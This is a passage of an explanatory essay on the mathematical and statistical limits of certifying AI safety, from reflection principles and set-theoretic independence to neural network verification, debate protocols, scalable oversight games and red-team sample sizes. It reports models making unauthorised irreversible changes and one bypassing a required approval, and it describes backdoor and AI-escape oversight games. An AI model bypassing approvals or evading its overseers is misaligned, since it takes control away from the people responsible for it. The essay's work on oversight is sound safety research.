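Solomon Feferman found in 1962 that with a slightly stronger step, every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some version of some stage. This step, called uniform reflection, covers infinitely many cases at once. For every formula φ(*x*), the next stage adds "for every number *x*, if the previous stage proves φ(*x*), then φ(*x*)".

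Feferman's original proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues give a shorter one that shows more clearly where the answer comes from. For any statement φ of arithmetic, one can write a program that computes an ordering of some whole numbers that has no infinite descending sequence if and only if φ is true. When this ordering is used to number the stages, the resulting systems prove that induction along it is valid, and φ follows. But the case for trusting each stage rests on the stages before it, so the stages are worth trusting only if the ordering has no infinite descending sequence. Knowing that it has none amounts to knowing that φ is true.

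Pakhomov and colleagues also calculate how many stages are needed. If the stages may follow any computable ordering that PA can prove is linear, ω+1 stages are enough for every true statement of the form "this program answers every input", and some of these statements need more than ω. More complicated statements may need ω<sup>2</sup>+1 stages, or ω<sup>3</sup>+1, and so on. These bounds depend only on a statement's logical form. Turing had considered classifying theorems by "depth", according to how many stages it takes to prove them, but a deep theorem and a trivial one of the same form have the same bound.

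One might try to avoid the trick by fixing a path in advance, which means choosing one description for every stage, with each stage building on the ones below it. Feferman showed that along some paths uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic. Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories* (1962) that other paths miss some truths, even though they pass through all the stages. In a mailing-list post, the logician Torkel Franzen (2003) described their result as very general, since it depends only on the existence of paths that are definable in a certain way. A path that proves every truth of arithmetic is, as Walsh notes, harder to define than the set of those truths, so someone who could pick out such a path would not need it to find them.

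A program cannot choose the stages either. If a program listed acceptable descriptions that all led to true axioms, the systems they describe would together form one system whose axioms a program could list. By Gödel's theorem, that system would leave some true statements unproved.

Adding stronger axioms is still informative with standard descriptions. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) by induction along a particular ordering whose length is the ordinal ε<sub>0</sub>. On a scale that counts consistency steps above a weak base system, Walsh gives PA the value ε<sub>0</sub>, and PA plus its own consistency the value ε<sub>0</sub> × 2. Logicians rely on descriptions that seem natural to them for such comparisons, but nobody has found a convincing definition of "natural" that would let them prove which descriptions qualify.

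### Large cardinals and the continuum hypothesis

Most of mathematics can be developed from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Set theorists strengthen ZFC with large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. One of the smallest is an inaccessible cardinal. If there is one, the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. ZFC also remains consistent when we add that fact as an axiom, and so on. A single large cardinal axiom therefore lets us prove many consistency statements that we would otherwise have to add one at a time, and it is also motivated by an idea about sets.

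These axioms have settled questions that ZFC leaves open, such as whether every projective set has a well-defined length in the sense of measure theory. Projective sets are the sets of real numbers obtained from simple ones by repeatedly taking complements and projections (the "shadows" of sets in higher dimensions). In the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel proved that if there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals, a much stronger assumption than the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, then in certain infinite games one of the two players always has a winning strategy. It follows that every projective set has a well-defined length, and that every uncountable projective set has as many members as there are real numbers.

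The continuum hypothesis extends this last claim to all sets of real numbers. It states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it. Cohen's method, called forcing, starts with a model of set theory (a structure in which the axioms hold) and adds new sets to it.

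In 1967 Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that large cardinals do not decide the continuum hypothesis, although Gödel had hoped they would. Forcing that is small compared with a large cardinal leaves that cardinal intact, and a small forcing is enough to make the hypothesis true or to make it false. So any standard large cardinal axiom, however strong, is compatible with both the hypothesis and its negation, provided the axiom itself is consistent.

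No known level of the series settles the continuum hypothesis. As with the gatekeeper who only runs programs for longer, this is a limit of the series, since other axioms do decide the hypothesis. But those axioms disagree. Gödel's axiom of constructibility implies that the hypothesis is true, and the proper forcing axiom, which many set theorists study, implies that it is false.

### Do the axioms form a single line?

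Logicians compare axiom systems by consistency strength. S is at most as strong as T if a weak base system proves that S is consistent whenever T is. In general, some systems can't be compared this way, and there are endless sequences in which each system is weaker than the last. Yet the systems that mathematicians actually use seem to form a single line with no endless descent. Measurable cardinals come from measure theory, Ramsey cardinals from problems about colouring graphs and compact cardinals from logic, but set theorists can usually show that one implies the consistency of another. If stronger systems branched in different directions, logicians would have to choose among them as well as move to stronger ones.

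According to Walsh, these systems also agree on the arithmetic questions they both settle, even when they contradict each other about sets. Steel takes this as a sign that there is "one road upward". Others have called it one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics.

In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, the logician Joel David Hamkins (2025) argues that the apparent linear order of theories by consistency strength may be an illusion. Some of his counterexamples are what he calls cautious versions of ZFC. A cautious version lists the axioms of ZFC one at a time, but stops if a proof is found, from the axioms listed so far, that ZFC is inconsistent. Assuming there is no such proof, the list never stops and contains exactly the axioms of ZFC, but its consistency is a strictly weaker claim than the consistency of ZFC. This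 is because the list would contain only finitely many axioms if it did stop, and ZFC can prove that any finite number of its own axioms are consistent. A more cautious version also stops at a proof that such a proof exists, and its consistency is a weaker claim again. This step can be repeated without end. Versions with different stopping conditions can be incomparable in strength.

Hamkins considers these systems natural, because a sensible person who found such a proof would stop and think. But they differ from ZFC only in how the list of axioms is described, and he points out that a closely related ranking, by whether one system can be interpreted in another, doesn't depend on the description. He also gives examples that are not redescriptions of one list, such as the axiom that there are at least as many inaccessible cardinals as the number of steps a particular program takes. For suitable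 programs, two axioms of this form are incomparable.

He also has doubts about the evidence for the line:

- Set theorists invented many large cardinals by strengthening earlier ones, so it is no surprise that these line up.
- In several cases the order is unknown. For example, nobody knows how one supercompact cardinal compares with two strongly compact ones.
- Set theorists mostly work with forcing and with inner models, which are smaller models inside a given one. Neither method changes which statements of arithmetic are true. To show that two systems are incomparable, one needs models that disagree about arithmetic, so these methods could never have revealed a branch.

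Defenders of the line reply that it includes more than large cardinals. Statements from other areas of mathematics, including some about infinite games, have turned out to match particular large cardinals exactly. The defenders also regard Hamkins's examples as artificial, since a natural kind of problem can have very unnatural instances. Hamkins answers that this argument relies too heavily on the word "natural", and challenges them to replace it with a precise property. Walsh and others are trying to do this, and their partial results suggest that natural systems are those one can reach by repeated reflection.

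The defenders are right that the axioms in use can be ranked in a single order of strength wherever anyone has been able to compare them. But Hamkins's point about methods makes this weaker evidence than it appears, and without a definition of "natural" nobody can prove that the next axiom will fit the ranking. He also observes that progress does not require a single ranking, because for any two consistent systems there is a third that is stronger than both, obtained by adding the statement that both are consistent.

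### A learning problem that ZFC does not settle

The answer to one question in machine learning theory depends on the size of the continuum. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017, published in revised form in 2019) illustrates the problem with advertising. A website's owner wants to show the advertisement that will interest the most visitors, but has data on only a sample of them. In the abstract version, visitors are points between 0 and 1, drawn from an unknown probability distribution on countably many points. From a sample, the learner must choose a finite set of points that captures nearly as much of the probability as any finite set could. The class of finite sets is learnable if a single sample size is large enough for every such distribution.

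Ben-David and colleagues translate this into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob some of them. Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's points, including those she did not send. They ask whether sending some fixed number of points is always enough, however large Alice's set is.

The link between learning and the game is easiest to see with a learner that needs *d* samples. Suppose the distribution gives equal probability to 3*d*/2 + 1 points, and the learner must capture more than two thirds of the probability. Its answer must then include more than *d* points, at least one of which it has not seen. Alice can leave out such a point, and Bob can recover it by running the learner on the points he received.

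If the points were whole numbers, Alice could send only the largest, and Bob could reply with every number up to it. For real numbers it depends on how many there are. If the continuum hypothesis is true, two points are enough, as *Learnability* (2019), a post on a logicians' mailing list, shows in effect. In that case one can arrange the real numbers in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors:

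1. Alice finds the point *a* that comes last in this order. All her other points are among its countably many predecessors.
2. For every *a*, she and Bob have agreed on a way to number *a* and its predecessors 1, 2, 3 and so on. She finds her point *b* with the highest number.
3. She sends *a* and *b*, and Bob replies with all the points numbered up to *b*.

In general, Alice can manage with *k* points if and only if the set of possible points is smaller than ℵ<sub>*k*</sub>, where ℵ<sub>0</sub> is the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ<sub>1</sub> is the next infinite size. The class is therefore learnable if and only if the continuum is smaller than ℵ<sub>ω</sub>, the first size above all of these. ZFC neither proves nor refutes this. The continuum hypothesis implies that the class is learnable, but the class could still be learnable if the hypothesis is false, since the continuum could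 be ℵ<sub>2</sub>. The standard large cardinal axioms do not settle the question either, by the argument of Levy and Solovay.

The problem is a single yes-or-no question, and the axioms don't imply either answer. News coverage called it undecidable, but Taylor (2019) points out in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* that the word is better kept for questions that no program can answer in general.

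A more serious objection is that a "learner" in this theorem is any mathematical function from samples to finite sets, even one that no computer could calculate. Alice and Bob's ordering of the real numbers comes from the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such an ordering exists but gives no way to compute it. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proves that no learner is Borel measurable, a condition that any practical procedure would meet. His argument is simplest for continuous functions. If Alice always drops one point and her choice varies continuously, moving the points slightly cannot change which one she drops, so it must always be, say, the third smallest. She then sends Bob the same message for infinitely many sets that differ only in their third point, and no finite reply from Bob can cover them all.

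Hart concludes that the result should have been titled "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX is the technical name of the problem. He also notes that visitors need not be represented by real numbers. If they are represented by fractions, of which there are only countably many, Alice can again send a single point. Ben-David and colleagues accept that their case may not arise in practice. The conclusion of the 2019 version, quoted in the note *learning undecidable*, also traces the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a function rather than an algorithm. The theorem gives a reason to be cautious about that definition, but it does not give an example of a real learning system whose performance depends on the axioms of set theory.

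### What carries over to AI evaluation

The continuum hypothesis is an imperfect parallel for questions about AI systems. Set theorists disagree about whether it has a definite answer, whereas a program either opens the safe at some step or never does. If a program did open the safe, tracing its run would give a proof in ZFC that it does. A proof that ZFC cannot settle the question would therefore show that the program never opens the safe. By contrast, Cohen's proof that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis did not show whether the hypothesis is true.

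This shortcut does not extend to the response rule, because a program may never answer some input even though ZFC cannot prove this. But the question of whether a program follows the rule still has a definite answer. Forcing cannot change that answer, so Levy and Solovay's method could not show that the question stays open at every level, and by Feferman's theorem the true answer is provable at some stage.

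The difficulty of recognising a trustworthy new axiom does carry over to AI evaluation. Suppose the AI assistant submits a program with a computer-checked proof of its safety, and the proof uses an unfamiliar axiom. Checking every step of the proof doesn't show whether the axiom is true. If the axiom is that a certain long list of statements is consistent, the list might, as in Turing's trick, contain a contradiction exactly when the program opens the safe. By accepting the axiom, the gatekeeper would then be assuming that the program never opens the safe, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

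A laboratory can avoid this by fixing its axioms in advance and rejecting any proof that goes beyond them, much as the reviewers of the Riemann proof checked that it used no unproven assumptions. But it will then never certify some safe programs. If it does accept new axioms, someone has to judge them. That judgement can rest on the kinds of reasons set theorists have for trusting large cardinals, which are decades of work without a contradiction, fruitful consequences, and agreement with axioms that arose elsewhere. These are good reasons, but they are not a certificate that a procedure could check. The laboratory also can't hand the whole task to a program, because any program that accepted only true axioms would still leave some safe programs without a proof.

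## Evaluators with limited time, and help from stronger systems

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an evaluator can decide whether a program will ever open the safe. A program with *m* bits of memory, including its position in its own code, can be in at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If it runs for more than 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. The evaluator can therefore run it for 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps, and if it hasn't opened the safe by then, it never will.

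This helps very little in practice. With 100 bits of memory, about enough to store a dozen letters, the run could take about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. A computer performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would need about 40,000 years.

### Why a time limit does not make checking quick

A gatekeeper might hope to save time by reading the code. Pérez-Acle proves that this can't always work. Let the rule be "do not open the safe within *T* steps", and suppose a gatekeeper D always gives the right verdict. One can then write a program that does the following:

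1. It reconstructs its own code.
2. It runs D on that code, with the time limit *T*, and waits for the verdict.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", it opens the safe. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing.

If D finished well within *T* steps, the program would have time to do the opposite of what D predicted, and D would be wrong. So D must spend roughly *T* steps on this program, allowing for the overhead of one program running another. The program is short, because the only part that grows with *T* is the number *T* written in its code. A gatekeeper can therefore need a billion steps to judge a program of a few hundred characters.

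Setting *T* to 2<sup>*m*</sup> gives the case of a machine with *m* bits of memory. A gatekeeper that judges every program on that machine correctly needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some of them. It also needs about *m* bits of memory, minus an amount that accounts for the length of its own code.

Pérez-Acle built this program for each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit, but one that ran it for half the time was always wrong because the program opened the safe two steps after the gatekeeper finished. Searching the code for the forbidden instruction also failed every time.

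A check that is always right is therefore no faster, in the worst case, than running the program in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden operation. A gatekeeper can be faster if it sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem also doesn't limit how fast typical programs can be checked, and an attacker would need to know how the gatekeeper works to write a worst-case program.

### How hard it is to verify a neural network

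An ordinary neural network always halts, so the difficulty in verifying it comes from the number of possible inputs. A typical question is whether any input in some region makes the network break a rule, for example whether any tiny change to a photograph of a stop sign makes the network label it differently.

In the most studied networks, each neuron passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But *n* neurons can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of activity. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding an input that makes the network break a rule is NP-complete.

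NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves them (P ≠ NP). An input that makes a network break the rule is a short certificate of the violation, but there may be no short certificate that the network never breaks it. The asymmetry between confirming violations and confirming safety therefore remains, in a weaker form, when everything is finite.

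Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a single-author preprint, turns this into a trilemma. No procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, general enough to recognise every aligned system over all inputs (Agarwal calls this completeness), and tractable, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. Any two of the three are possible:

- Solvers that work through the patterns of activity are sound and complete on bounded networks but can take exponential time.
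- Methods that pass a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, are sound and fast but often reach no verdict.
- Benchmarks and red-teaming are fast and can be set up to pass every aligned system, but they also pass some that are not aligned.

If P ≠ NP, the hardness result alone establishes the trilemma for precisely stated rules. Agarwal adds a second argument, that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs and a bad system might match a good one on all of them. This argument applies to evaluators that only query the system, but a verifier can also read its weights. In Agarwal's main example, a classifier outputs 1 for numbers above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, so anyone who can read θ can immediately tell whether the classifier is aligned.

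Agarwal also tested a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. A fast, sound method certified the required behaviour on up to 49% of a square of inputs and was inconclusive on larger portions. Agarwal takes this to confirm the second argument, but 49% of the square already contains infinitely many inputs. The method was inconclusive on larger portions because its ranges became too loose. An exact method could easily check the whole square, since 32 neurons divide the plane into at most 529 pieces on which the network is linear.

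The annual competition for verification tools shows what sizes of network researchers now try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest is an image classifier, and some of its test problems allow only a single pixel to change. Another benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters but only five input numbers. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, uses networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters with two or three layers. Its problems allow changes of at most 1/255 in each pixel of a very small image. These are the sizes attempted, and tools often run out of time on hard problems. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has a formula for "harmful answer"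 that a tool could check.

The competition's rules also make violations easier to check than compliance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that causes it, and the organisers check that input by running the network on it. Accepting a verdict that the network obeys the rule requires trusting the tool. Rounding errors complicate even the check for violations. In earlier years the organisers accepted inputs that were very slightly outside the permitted region, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be marked correct. The tool that came second in 2026 was written in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, so AI is already helping to build evaluators.

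Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some differences between models are invisible to every efficient evaluator.

### Proofs, questions and debates

With help from a stronger system, an evaluator can certify more than it could alone, even if it doesn't trust that system. In the simplest case, the helper finds and writes out a proof, and the evaluator checks each step. With proofs of polynomial length, this method covers exactly the problems in NP. A helper can prove that a network breaks a rule by sending one input that triggers the violation, but it may have no short way to prove that the network never breaks the rule.

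An interactive proof can get around this. The evaluator asks the helper a series of random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error. Suppose the helper claims that no input of *n* bits breaks the rule. The evaluator writes the rule and the network as a polynomial *f* that equals 1 for inputs that break the rule and 0 for the others. (This may require extra variables for intermediate results.) The sum of *f* over all inputs is the number of violations, which the helper claims is 0. They do all the arithmetic modulo a very large prime number:

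1. The helper leaves the first variable open, adds up *f* over all values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial *g* in one variable.
2. The evaluator checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The evaluator picks a random number *r*, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks the helper to show in the same way that the remaining sum is *g*(*r*).
4. When every variable has been replaced by a number, the evaluator computes *f* once and compares the result.

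If the claimed total is false, the helper must send a wrong polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the wrong polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value at a random *r*, and the helper must defend another false claim. This continues until the last step, where the evaluator can detect the error directly. The protocol takes only one round per variable, although the sum has exponentially many terms.

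Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. But the helper may need exponential time.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this as a safety method in 2018. Suppose the first debater claims that a long computation outputs "yes" and the second denies it:

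1. The first debater states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. The second debater chooses the half that it says contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until only one step is left, and the judge checks that step.

If the first debater's answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and an honest opponent can choose that half. Each round halves the part in dispute, so a computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. Debate between systems with unlimited computing power can also solve any problem in PSPACE. If the judge can question copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with each other, debate can solve any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

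### When the judge has to ask a person

On mathematically precise problems, then, one helper and a judge who asks random questions can do as much as two debaters. But many questions about AI systems, such as whether a contract is fair, depend on human judgement, which is a black box because it returns answers without revealing how it reached them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the theorem that interactive proofs reach PSPACE is false in general when the computation can consult a black box.

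The interactive proof above shows why. In its last step, the evaluator has to compute *f* at random numbers, although the original question used only zeros and ones. It can do this if it has a formula for *f*. A person can judge whether a particular clause is fair, but their judgment is undefined if the clause's first bit is replaced with a number such as 7,304. Debate avoids this problem because it ends with an ordinary question that a person can answer.

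A different weakness of the original debate proposal was that it allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power, so a protocol might require it to search through every possible solution, which no real system could do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which the honest debater needs only slightly more time than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited power. The first debater writes out its whole argument, the second points to one step, and the judge asks people only about that step. This works for any problem whose solution people could verify by reading an argument of polynomial length, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the argument's length.

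People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. In one example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It might claim that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with the claim. This version works only if small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer much. An average of many opinions meets that condition, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not.

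A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. If the final answer changes by no more than the largest error in any one probability, the published protocol's constants imply that settling one objection requires about 20 million human judgements. A computer-checked version of the theorem has different constants, and a practical protocol would presumably need far fewer judgements. The theorem also takes human judgement as the standard, so it does not protect against mistakes that most people make. It shows that an honest winning strategy exists, but developers would still have to train a system that finds it.

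### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Writing out the whole argument may be impractical, and shorter debates have a serious problem. Suppose the first debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the claim into ten statements, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. The second debater can quickly show that the number is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten statements is false. But to find out which one, it would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, and the first debater may not know either.

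This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments. To solve it, they change the second debater's task. The prover still splits its claim into smaller ones, but the estimator now only has to assign a probability to each. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

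In the example, the estimator could give each of the ten statements a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with exactly one of them being false, which is enough for the original claim to fail. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the factor is, so the estimator wins when neither side can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

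The drawback is that the judge rejects some correct arguments. If a correct argument depends on all 100 of its steps, the estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion by assigning each step a probability of 99%, and the prover may be unable to show that any of these numbers is unreasonable. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not change the conclusion. One stable argument is enough, but the prover may be unable to find one for some true claims. The main results cover problems for which both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a judge could check with access to human judgement.

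An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and joined the revised version of July 2026 as coauthors. Even specialists can miss a flaw in an argument about oversight, which is a reason to have computers check such theorems.

### Supervision in steps

A laboratory could also use a trusted AI system to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. The previous sections considered whether such a chain could ever be certain to work, while Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often it would succeed. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with chess's Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They measured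 general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
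| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | Overseer | 9.4% |

These estimates assume the best number of steps for each game, and they generally fall as the gap grows. In Debate, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its much better result overstates its advantage over the other games. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to detect.

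Using more steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose the final system is 500 points stronger than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. If both sides benefit equally from general ability, the formula gives a 15% chance of success with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three and 3% with ten. Even against an equal, the overseer fails about a quarter of the time, so adding steps eventually lowers the chance that all of them succeed.

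In the three games where overseers gained more from general ability, the best number of steps increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues measured single games and calculated the results for chains of supervision rather than running them. They assumed that the steps are independent and that the trends continue for stronger models. Failures would not be independent if a trained overseer secretly shared its opponent's goals. The models also behaved deceptively only because they were instructed to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real oversight, but the trade-off applies to any chain in which each step can fail.

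### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers aim for proofs of safety instead of relying mainly on tests. Their approach, called Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

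A powerful AI system that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a small, well-understood program could check it. The proof could also be about a simpler controller or a plan that a huge neural network has produced, rather than about the network itself.

Critics, including Andrew Dickson, object that a proof about a model of the world need not hold in the real world. Nobody can model human bodies or societies in enough detail to prove that a new molecule or a persuasive message is harmless. Similarly, Agarwal argues that verifying a network on a limited set of inputs can be easier than ensuring that the set covers what the system will meet in use. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that developers can begin with narrow applications that engineers already model well.

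Two benchmarks from the verification competition show this gap. One requires a proof that a controller keeps a drone stable, but Ladner and colleagues report that it replaces the drone with a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The other concerns a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, which a second network generates. A proof would cover every image this network can generate from the permitted inputs, but the real camera might record something else. Engineers can measure how well such substitutes match a drone or a taxiway, but no comparable model exists for an AI assistant that talks to millions of people.

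## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

When nobody can model a system's surroundings well enough to prove the system safe, an evaluator can still run it many times and count the failures. The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and an evaluator runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So if the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, all *n* trials would pass less than 5% of the time. When no failures are seen, statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper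 by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses. Language models answer billions of queries every day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). The true rate could also be zero, because the trials only make rates above 0.1% implausible.

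For any given failure rate above zero, a large enough test has a 95% chance of revealing a failure. But no single test size is large enough for every rate, and no number of clean trials establishes that a system never fails. The gatekeeper that watches a program for *n* steps has a similar limit.

A few repeated runs are enough to catch common failures, but many evaluations don't include even a few. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) had nine models work repeatedly on 20 office tasks in a simulated company and checked the database after each run for unauthorised, irreversible changes. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the first set of models, a single run caused none 80% of the time on average. In a later set, the average was 57.5%, but this was based on only five combinations. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, bypassed a required approval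 in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an evaluator needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Much rarer failures can come from the randomness in a model's answers. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

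### Rules for claiming that a danger is absent

Several papers from 2026 turn this arithmetic into rules for negative claims. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask the evaluator to name a threshold rate and then test whether the results rule out any rate at or above it. They also give a sequential version, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They find that, by this standard, several widely cited negative findings used too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

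The same reasoning applies to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system's help. A small study will often find no significant difference even if the system helps a good deal. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers state beforehand how large an effect would matter and must then show that the real effect is smaller. It also recommends recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern.

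The two papers seem to disagree about testing many dangers at once because they consider corrections to opposite claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the Bonferroni correction, which with ten tests cuts the allowed error rate for each to a tenth. When the evaluator is trying to show that a capability is absent, this makes safety harder to claim and raises the upper limit after a clean result from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that the correction can hide real risks, since it also makes it harder for researchers to show that a system helps attackers.

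*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Suppose harmful outputs occur either at rate *p*, which is too high, or at half that rate, which is acceptable. The probability of a clean result in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> in the first case and (1 − *p*/2)<sup>*n*</sup> in the second. Dividing the first probability by the second gives about e<sup>−*pn*/2</sup>, the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the rate is too high.

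Suppose the laboratory can run at most 100,000 trials and counts a result as informative only if it at least halves those odds. Then *pn*/2 must be at least ln 2, so *p* must be at least about 1.4 in 100,000. The paper's impossibility theorem is that no clean result from 100,000 or fewer trials is informative if *p* is below this rate. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, for instance, 100,000 clean trials lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 38%. The converse is also a theorem in the paper, so if *p* is above this rate, some number of clean trials within the limit is enough.

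| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Clean trials that halve the odds | Clean trials that divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column is for a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Public benchmarks of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts are large enough to test for failures that occur 1% of the time. Even one failure in 520 trials is evidence for the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

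The theorem uses "informative" in a narrow sense. Even below the boundary, 100,000 clean trials give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate, which may be low enough for some harms. The boundary also depends on the laboratory's budget and the scoring rule, since a judge who counts borderline outputs as failures will find more failures. The paper does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of how often such harms occur.

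All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. A model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra variation adds less evidence than an independent prompt would. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. The correction is approximate, but dependence of this kind always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

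An expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has likewise completed only one trial. A second independent trial requires someone, preferably another expert, to start over.

### A condition that is rare in testing

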